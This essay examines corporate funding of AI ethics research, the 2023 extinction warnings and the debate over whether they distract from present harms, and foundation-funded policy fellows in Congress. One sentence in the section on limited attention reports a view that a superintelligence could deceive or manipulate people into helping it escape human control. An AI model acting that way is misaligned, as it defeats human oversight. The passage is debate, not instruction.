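The comparison between technology and tobacco companies fails in several places, some of which Abdalla and Abdalla concede. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their files. Nobody has comparable files from the technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove an intention to influence academics. Doctors can count deaths from smoking, but the effect of a recommendation algorithm on democracy is hard to establish, even for a researcher with no ties to the industry.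 Doctors could also study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, while researchers often can't examine an AI system unless its owner lets them.

Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly because tobacco provokes disgust. Academics who read early drafts had insisted that peer review was enough protection, but engaged more critically after thinking about cigarettes. Disgust at tobacco is not evidence about Google, but the comparison is a good answer to the argument about peer review, because medical research is peer reviewed and still has a problem with sponsors. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite reviews of clinical trials in which company sponsorship was associated with results that favoured the sponsor, even where the methods were rigorous. Neither paper reports a comparable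 test for AI ethics research.

Google has used the same reasoning. When the Campaign for Accountability criticised Google's payments to academics in 2017, Google replied that the group took money from Oracle, a company with an interest in hurting Google.

### Sponsors and partners

Young and colleagues wrote about their own community's main conference, the conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), which grew out of a series of workshops and became independent in 2018. Google sponsored it in each of its first three years. In 2021 the sponsors included DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter, OpenAI, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology companies, and the smaller executive committee had nobody from a civil rights or activist group.

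Their main example is a paper from the 2021 conference about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics funded a team from Northeastern University to audit the software, and the two sides agreed in advance which questions the audit would cover. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The team tested whether the software met a guideline in US employment law, under which a selection method is suspect if any group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. (If 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women must.) The software met the guideline, and Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

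The authors had disclosed all of this in the published paper, and the result may well be correct. Young and colleagues object that the reviewers, who read an anonymous version, may not have known who had paid, and that the team would probably not have submitted the paper if the software had failed. That last point is a guess, but if it holds for audits generally, the conference proceedings will include only successful audits, even if each one is honest. Christo Wilson, the lead author, also sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. Young and colleagues disclosed a small conflict of their own, which is that they know the founder of one of Pymetrics's competitors.

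They asked for a public registry of research funding covering whole laboratories and departments, and for many more activists on the programme. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022 but kept its company sponsors, and the community remains divided about them. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports a vote in the summer of 2025 on statements about the conference, open to members of the community. Of those who voted on whether FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations, 34% agreed and 43% disagreed. On a proposal to reduce the need for sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees, 72% were against. Only 128 people took part, all volunteers, so the vote may not represent the whole community.

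Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple soon joined them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) became a partner, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other advocacy groups followed in December 2017 (Axios, 2017). The six companies funded the Partnership in its early years. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the companies had no say over how it spent their money on particular projects, and its rules reserve half the board seats for non-profits.

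Some members doubted that these rules gave them any influence. Abdalla and Abdalla quote The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) for the view that no non-profit had any power in the Partnership, and that the names of the ACLU and MIT mainly gave it legitimacy. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes. It wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

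Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said its work on fairness and transparency had already influenced some companies, but she wouldn't name them, so outsiders couldn't check. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership takes positions where it expects to have the most effect. It had taken a side on another issue, opposing the use of algorithms to decide which defendants stay in jail before trial. But its members Amazon and Microsoft were well-known sellers of facial recognition, and an organisation that seeks consensus can't easily call for a ban on its members' products, even if no company orders it not to. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for such bans while they were members, which suggests that membership didn't silence them.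 Their membership may still have made the companies look more open to criticism than they were.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

The best-known conflict of these years was between Google and Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. At the 2020 FAccT conference, the team rented a flower shop for a fair where activist groups, including opponents of police surveillance in Los Angeles, could present their work. Later that year, Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender and others. It warned that large language models, the technology ChatGPT later made famous, consume a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from the internet, and write so fluently that people credit them with understanding.

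Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google didn't meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. In early December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minorities.

Gebru says that Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told employees that she had resigned. He said that the paper fell short of Google's standards because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. In *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology*, a report for a research ethics course, Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2021)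 treat the case as direct company control of research. Young and colleagues call it an attempt at censorship.

Gebru offered to leave under certain conditions, but Google chose when she left, so "dismissal" is more accurate than "resignation". Dean's objections to the paper are harder to judge. FAccT's reviewers accepted it, and gaps in a paper's literature review are usually a reason to revise it rather than withdraw it. But without Google's internal reviews, outsiders can't tell how much the scientific objections mattered compared with the embarrassment to a company that was building the kind of models the paper criticized.

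The episode failed as an attempt to suppress a paper, because the dispute made the paper famous. Milder interventions are probably more effective. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing about certain topics. If a researcher follows such advice or drops the topic, nobody outside the company finds out. This is good evidence for part of the crowding-out claim, that companies can restrain the risk researchers they employ, but it doesn't show that they have the same power over professors who receive their grants.

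Gebru concluded that she needed an employer that didn't sell AI. In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which later became one of the main critics of the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development. DAIR started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and other donors, about an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI in 2017. The foundations have less reason than Google to stop a paper about language models. But Ford and MacArthur also sponsored FAccT, so independent AI ethics, like AI safety, came to depend on a small number of donors.

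### How much of AI research belongs to companies

Researchers still depend on companies after leaving their payroll. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, according to earlier figures cited in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023). The main reason is cost, since training even a modest language model could cost more than $1 million. In 2021 Google spent more on DeepMind alone than the US government spent on all non-military AI. Companies were also hiring about 65% of new North American PhDs in AI by the time of Stanford's 2021 AI Index, up from about 44% in 2010.

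Aitken and colleagues took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 44 had at least one author from a company. Company influence extended beyond authorship, because 87 of the papers used a model that someone else had already trained, and nearly all such models came from companies. Even a professor with no company grant would usually have been studying what a company had chosen to build and release.

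Aitken and colleagues caution that this reliance doesn't prove that companies have captured the field. A researcher can use Google's model to show what is wrong with it, as long as Google releases it.

Companies have kept their lead. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that they produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from about 60% the year before. These figures count notable models rather than the largest ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 96%. Universities still produced more of the most cited papers.

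## The warnings of 2023 and the argument that they distract

The argument that fear of extinction distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (New York Times, June 2016), Kate Crawford complained that warnings by Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences, while engineers were building sexism and racism into algorithms that already sorted people. According to MediaPost, she was then a principal researcher at Microsoft, so even this early version of the argument came from someone with a funding tie to a technology company.

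That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a longer case in the journal Nature (Crawford and Calo 2016). They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year, and they warned that hospitals, courts and employers were using AI systems without any agreed method for finding out how the systems affected people. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records the program learned from rarely included them among the patients who needed further care. Explaining the mistake required knowing the hospital's rules as well as its data.

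Crawford and Calo believed that thought experiments, such as the machine that destroys humanity and the self-driving car that has to choose whom to run over, had dominated the public debate at the expense of research on AI in use. They still called thought experiments valuable, and mainly wanted funders to pay for more of this research. The shortage of research they described was real, but they didn't show that fear of superintelligence had caused it. Company secrecy or the novelty of the systems might explain it just as well.

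### Two warnings in ten weeks

The argument in 2016 was mostly about what researchers study, but in the spring of 2023 it shifted to what governments and newspapers discuss.

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. Products already on the market could stay there, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Hendrix (2023), in *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*, counted more than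 1,000 signatories by 29 March, including Musk, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks. The number later passed 30,000, but MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) reported that no laboratory had paused.

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as evidence that AI poses profound risks, and several of the paper's authors objected within days. Emily Bender wrote on Twitter that the letter seemed to feed AI hype while claiming to point out the technology's dangers (Fortune, 2023). In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said the letter's account of AI benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell by then worked for Hugging Face,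 a company that hosts openly available AI models and could lose business if governments restricted them.

Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), replied to the letter on 31 March. DAIR agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including worker exploitation, data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. DAIR wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products produce. It didn't want academics to decide these matters, because many depend on Silicon Valley for money. It wanted gig workers, artists and immigrants to have a say.

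DAIR went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of these harms. The signers asked whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs, and they proposed watermarks and liability for damage caused by AI. But they wrote about propaganda and job losses as things that might happen, and they did not mention the people who filter a chatbot's outputs for a living or the artists whose work trained it.

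Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time on 29 March 2023 that AI development should stop altogether. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied on 15 May that his warnings were science fiction dressed up as science, and that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years. The next day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate panel that regulation would be critical.

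On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Brave (in a) new world*, an article on medical chatbots, puts the number of signers at more than 350. They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, adds that executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta".

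In June the editors of Nature published *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the doomsday story encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They compared the story to "a magician’s sleight of hand", a phrase that Price (2024) quotes in arguing against them in *Big bang, low bar*.

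### The argument from limited attention

Most critics that summer asserted that talk of extinction distracts, without saying how. The clearest mechanism came in July from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. Three of them are professors at universities in Montreal. The fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, which shows how divided the companies were, since the head of Google's own AI laboratory had just signed the statement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

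1. Governments, researchers and funders have limited time, money and attention. A government can pass only so many laws in a year.
2. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on one subject.
3. If extinction becomes a global priority, attention and resources will therefore move away from surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and other near-term harms.
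4. Rules written for a future superintelligence may do little about these harms, and may even get in the way of remedies.
5. The near-term harms are well documented, while extinction through a rogue AI is very unlikely.

Conclusion: extinction should not be a global priority.

They give limits on the open release of AI models as an example of how rules can get in the way. Such limits make sense to someone who fears an AI that spreads beyond human control. But open release lets outsiders inspect the models and may keep a few companies from monopolising them.

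Critics of the warnings also argue that attention to near-term harms does not come at the expense of preventing extinction. They say that before an AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories and power plants, and each step would give people time to notice and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced, because a superintelligence could deceive or manipulate people into helping it long before that automation was complete.

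The weakest step in the distraction argument is the claim that near-term harms will lose attention. If attention is limited, more of it for extinction means less for something else, but that could be an unrelated issue such as tax reform. Near-term harms might even get more attention, since Richards and colleagues themselves write that discussing rogue AI draws politicians and the public to AI safety, though they worry that it could backfire.

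Calo argued in Undark that the word "priority" in the statement was revealing, because giving priority to one thing means putting something else second. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety answered this kind of criticism by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, and he named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent too. In August, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time, that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues believe much the same, but conclude from it that nobody needs to bring up extinction.

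Price disputed the claim that extinction is too unlikely to worry about. He is a philosopher at Cambridge who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn, so he had a stake in the answer. His rule is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of killing everyone. Anyone who dismisses the danger would therefore need to be almost certain that it doesn't exist. Price argues that Nature's editors couldn't have been that certain while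 scientists of Russell's standing disagreed with them.

Richards and colleagues had already compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. They point out that we spend very little on stopping asteroids, which could also wipe us out. Price accepts that the objection would have force if the probabilities were tiny, but says that those people claim for AI are far higher. So the two sides disagree about a probability that nobody can calculate. Even if everyone accepted Price's rule, it would establish only that extinction deserves some attention, not how many days a legislator should spend on it or whether those days would be taken from work on a privacy bill.

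### What the companies stood to gain

Between 2016 and 2023 Calo's argument changed. He and Crawford had criticised researchers for looking in the wrong place. Now he argued that the industry itself would benefit if the public fixated on extinction. He knew and respected many of the signers and thought most of them sincerely worried, so his argument doesn't require them to be lying. It has four parts:

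1. A technology that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Businesses that hear this will worry about being left behind, and will buy it.
2. The warnings raise the status of the people closest to AI, because they seem to be the ones who understand the danger.
3. A distant threat is cheap to deal with. Calo expected white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, which cost far less than repairing the damage from bias, lost jobs and energy use.
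4. Politicians who think AI is that powerful will be afraid of losing to China, and will hesitate to regulate their own companies.

Conclusion: talk of extinction brings AI companies customers, influence and easier rules.

In another version of the argument, only the leading companies benefit. If fear of extinction leads to a ban on releasing powerful models openly, companies that sell access to closed models lose some of their competitors.

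All this fits the statement much better than the letter. The leading laboratories ignored the letter, which would have delayed them by six months, but their chief executives signed the statement, which called for no specific action. Musk may have had a different commercial motive for signing the letter, which was to slow down a rival rather than to advertise the technology. He announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and a pause would have given him time to catch up with OpenAI.

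*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, questioned the industry leaders' sincerity. It argued that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. One of Calo's readers replied in a comment under his essay that the signers may face a collective action problem, because a company that stops alone leaves the field to competitors who may be less careful. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it is also a reason to ask for a rule that stops everyone, which the statement didn't do. Altman did ask the Senate for regulation, though Calo found it telling that Altman also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if European rules became too burdensome.

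Some companies took the critics' side. In November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative and "somewhat futuristic" predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction. If the warnings were good advertising for AI in general, Meta and Cohere should have welcomed them, because they build or sell the same technology. Their opposition makes more sense if the warnings threatened to bring rules that suited OpenAI and Google better than Meta and Cohere. Companies can also benefit from the claim that the warnings are a distraction, as Meta would if it led governments to leave openly released models alone.

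### Three questions about each alleged effect

Swoboda and colleagues asked the same questions about each of the four effects in their reconstruction of the argument. Does the effect exist? Does talk of existential risk cause it? Would it distract from near-term harms if it did? Their answers come down to this:

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
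|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate policy discussions and push for self-regulation | They are prominent, but not alone | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could |
| Companies steer discussion toward the future | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
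| Politicians write laws for future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues have a good case on the prominence of executives. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, legal scholars and pandemic scientists among the signers, and executives dominate policy discussions in industries where nobody talks about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. That comparison doesn't show whether the AI executives are sincere or whether AI is an unusual product that sells better when it seems dangerous.

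Their evidence about what companies talk about is weaker. In February 2024 Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, and the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as a sign that companies worry about immediate harms. But Pichai was responding to a scandal, and what a company says when it has no choice is little evidence of what it prefers to discuss. They also cite whistleblowers who complained in July 2024 that OpenAI's contracts kept employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, and infer that OpenAI wants less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company can easily silence its staff about specific failures while its chief executive talks about extinction in general.

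Their evidence about politicians comes mainly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They take the veto as evidence that talk of extinction was not driving politics. But a governor can only veto a bill that the legislature has passed, so legislators had spent part of their session on catastrophic risk. The veto doesn't show whether this kept them from taking up a bill on bias or privacy.

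Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction. Someone worried about bias might want to clean up training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless. But they reject the claim that the distraction is large. The four effects come from editorials and news reports, however, and the argument from limited attention doesn't depend on any of them. A warning could use up a committee's time even if it raised no investment and no executive testified. Swoboda and colleagues answer that version only with the general point that attention isn't always zero-sum, and their evidence is a test that Erich Grunewald published in December 2023.

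### Grunewald's test

Grunewald noticed that both sides were stating as fact something nobody had checked. He works in AI governance and disclosed that he is closer to people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. He looked at five kinds of evidence and found some reason to think the warnings had not, so far, reduced attention to current harms.

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and between June and November members of Congress introduced bills on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Grunewald counted the British summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with matters related to existential risk, as some evidence for the argument that existential risk distracts. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and one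 topic would push out another later, when bills compete for scarce committee time and votes.

The most elaborate part of the test uses Google searches from January 2022 onwards. To separate the effect of the warnings from that of the AI boom, Grunewald assumed a simple causal model in which general interest in AI raises interest in both existential risk and, say, algorithmic bias. Interest in existential risk may also directly affect interest in algorithmic bias, and he wanted to estimate this direct effect. Roughly, he compared times when people were equally interested in AI but differed in how much they searched for existential risk. He treated everything else that affects searches as unobserved variables and assumed that these were independent of each other.

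He reported the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. An effect of −0.3 means that when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, searches for the topic fall by 0.3 standard deviations. Grunewald calls such effects relatively weak, since 0.3 is the distance from the 50th to the 62nd percentile. These are seven of his 14 topics:

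| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
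| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

(Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The last column compares the months between the release of ChatGPT and the warnings with the months after the warnings.)

The interval includes zero for ten of the 14 topics, so the model shows no clear effect on them. Grunewald mentions copyright as a possible exception, and notes that many searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero, though only just. The model shows clear gains for a critic and a campaign group, and clear losses for two subjects, copyright and AI ethics. One would expect this pattern if the warnings made the critics famous for disagreeing with them. People who look up Bender after reading about the pause letter may learn about biased language models, or they may only want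 to know who she is.

As a check, Grunewald ran the model on people who warn about extinction, since the warnings should have made their names more popular. The estimates were +0.3 for Russell, +0.2 for Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and only +0.1 for Yudkowsky. Grunewald took this as mild support for the model because most of the signs were right. But the estimate for Yudkowsky is also a reason to distrust results near zero. His article in Time was one of the main events of that spring, and if the model shows an effect of only 0.1 for him, it could easily miss a real loss of the same size for algorithmic bias.

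The deeper problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both things being compared. Suppose a company releases a startling new image generator. In the same week, people search for "AI extinction" because it frightens them and for "copyright" because artists are suing. The two searches will rise together even if neither affects the other, and controlling for general interest in AI may not remove all of the correlation. The error can also go the other way. If the warnings made people more interested in AI, and these people then read about bias, the model attributes this benefit to general interest instead of the warnings. Grunewald admits that his model leaves out likely confounders and calls the evidence weak. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, later avoided the problem by randomly assigning headlines to participants.

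His third kind of evidence was Twitter follower counts. AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Counts jumped suddenly around that time for Bender, for Arvind Narayanan, who co-writes the newsletter AI Snake Oil, and for Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. This evidence has the same weakness as the searches for Bender's name, because arguing with famous opponents attracts followers.

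Money is harder to win by being famous, so the grants are more interesting. Grunewald looked up what two large funders of AI ethics, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, had given to three organisations:

| Funder and recipient | Grants from 2019 to 2021 | Grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $210,000 (2019), $200,000 (2020), $570,000 over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
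| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years (2021) | $1.1 million over two years |
| Ford to AI for the People | $300,000 (2021) | None listed |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $500,000 over two years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years (2021) | $350,000 over two years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1 million over two years (2021) | None listed |

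Ford made its 2023 grants in August, after the warnings. Its grant to the Algorithmic Justice League is about $443,000 a year, nearly four times the yearly amount of the 2021 grant. In November ten foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. So the warnings clearly didn't stop these funders from supporting such work. But Ford and MacArthur had chosen AI ethics years before, and were among the least likely to change their minds. Any distraction would appear first among donors who were new to AI in 2023 and had to pick a cause. Grunewald also points out that foundations take months to decide on a grant, and that MacArthur may have made its 2023 grants before the warnings.

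Grunewald's last comparison is with environmentalism. Defenders of the warnings often say that nobody accuses climate activists of distracting from overfishing or the decline of birds. He doesn't think this proves much. Few environmentalists care only about present harms, so hardly anyone would make the complaint, and perhaps someone should. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide. It became less deadly in richer countries while climate change got more attention, but deaths might have fallen faster without that shift in attention.

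Grunewald considered each kind of evidence weak on its own but thought that together they were convincing enough to shift the odds. That would be right if their errors were independent, but they aren't, because the boom that followed ChatGPT could have hidden a loss in nearly all of them at once.

He eventually came to think that people were arguing about the wrong thing. If they agreed on how likely extinction is, he wrote, they would also agree on how much attention it deserves. This may be true of the distraction claim, but it doesn't work for the amplification claim, which his data don't address. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has especially strong reason to care whether the warnings bring money and influence to the companies that might cause it.

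## Funded advisers, the Bletchley summit and the laws of 2023 and 2024

During the debate over open letters, Congress was looking for people who understood AI, and Open Philanthropy was paying for some of them. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* named several senators whose offices had such advisers. Critics could now make the distraction claim more directly, without relying on what the public read or searched for. They feared that the advisers would help write laws that covered future catastrophes but left out bias, privacy and copyright.

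### How the Horizon fellowships worked

The advisers came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit run by the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced the idea to his time at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and few programmes could train them. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship, and in January 2022 it set aside $2,869,940 for a first group of 15. Horizon became a separate organisation later that year.

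Fellows trained part-time for about two months and then looked for a host. If a host accepted them, the fellowship paid them to work there full-time for up to two years. By late 2023 most earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. The host got an expert for free, so demand was high. TechCongress, an older, similar programme, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020.

Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to federal agencies, and two to Congress. One of the ten joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights.

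Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the start. But under the call for applications, Open Philanthropy would pay some fellows directly and had to agree to any second term, as did the fellow and the host. A fellow who wanted to stay another year therefore had a reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought, even if it never refused a second term.

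The call was for people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. A document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon later dropped this wording, and it says it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Even without screening, a call like this can skew the group, because people who care mainly about biased hiring software, for example, are less likely to apply.

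Politico writes that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay fellows in Congress and in federal agencies. *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes the Senate's ethics manual. Under the manual, fellows may not work on issues that concern the company or industry funding them, and the senator must watch for conflicts of interest. These rules clearly cover a fellow whom Google pays to work on AI, but it is less clear whether they cover one funded by a foundation whose main donor owns shares in an AI company.

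The Senate hasn't enforced these rules well. In 2016 POGO reviewed 2,014 reports on Senate fellows and found poor compliance, including apparent conflicts of interest, as it recalled in *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. POGO had two fellows of its own on House committees when it wrote that piece.

Horizon has since found other donors, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it still depends on its first. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The largest 2024 gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage money for donors who don't have to be named. Horizon says it refuses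 money from companies and governments, and from anyone who seems to want a particular policy in return.

### What Politico found, and the replies

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. All three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before building advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees that deal with AI. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting on AI showed at least two fellows in the room.

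Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress has so little patience for technology that reformers may get only "one shot" before it loses interest. If he is right, a law on extinction could use up the only chance to pass a law on discrimination. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made a version of the amplification claim. She argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors because only a few companies could afford to meet the conditions of a licence.

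Open Philanthropy had close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI a grant, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, its head of AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Tim Stretton of POGO called the fellowships a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy advisers in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation.

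Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic money and spare smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems. That is true of firms that stay small, but one that wants to catch up with OpenAI would need the licence too, with less money to pay for lawyers and tests, so Raji's objection still stands. But while OpenAI's Altman had asked Congress for licensing, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June because it looked "like picking winners". Moskovitz said he would give any profit from his Anthropic shares to charity, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

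The senators' offices said senators made the decisions. Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides, and Young's fellow had little to do with AI. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law that subsidises chip factories. Zwetsloot described fellows who audited AI tools for fairness or helped the health department send out free COVID tests.

Some fellows disagreed openly with the funder. The first cohort's grant had placed Matt O'Shaughnessy at the Carnegie Endowment. His *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) warned against exaggerated claims about superintelligence a month before Politico's story. This is better evidence of the fellows' independence than Horizon's assurances, because he had nothing to gain from defending the programme at that point, but it doesn't show that his views were typical.

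### Placements are documented, effects mostly aren't

Nobody has traced a clause in a federal law to a Horizon fellow. Politico's article established where fellows worked and that their duties could include drafting bills. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow helped with the licensing plan, and Congress never passed the plan.

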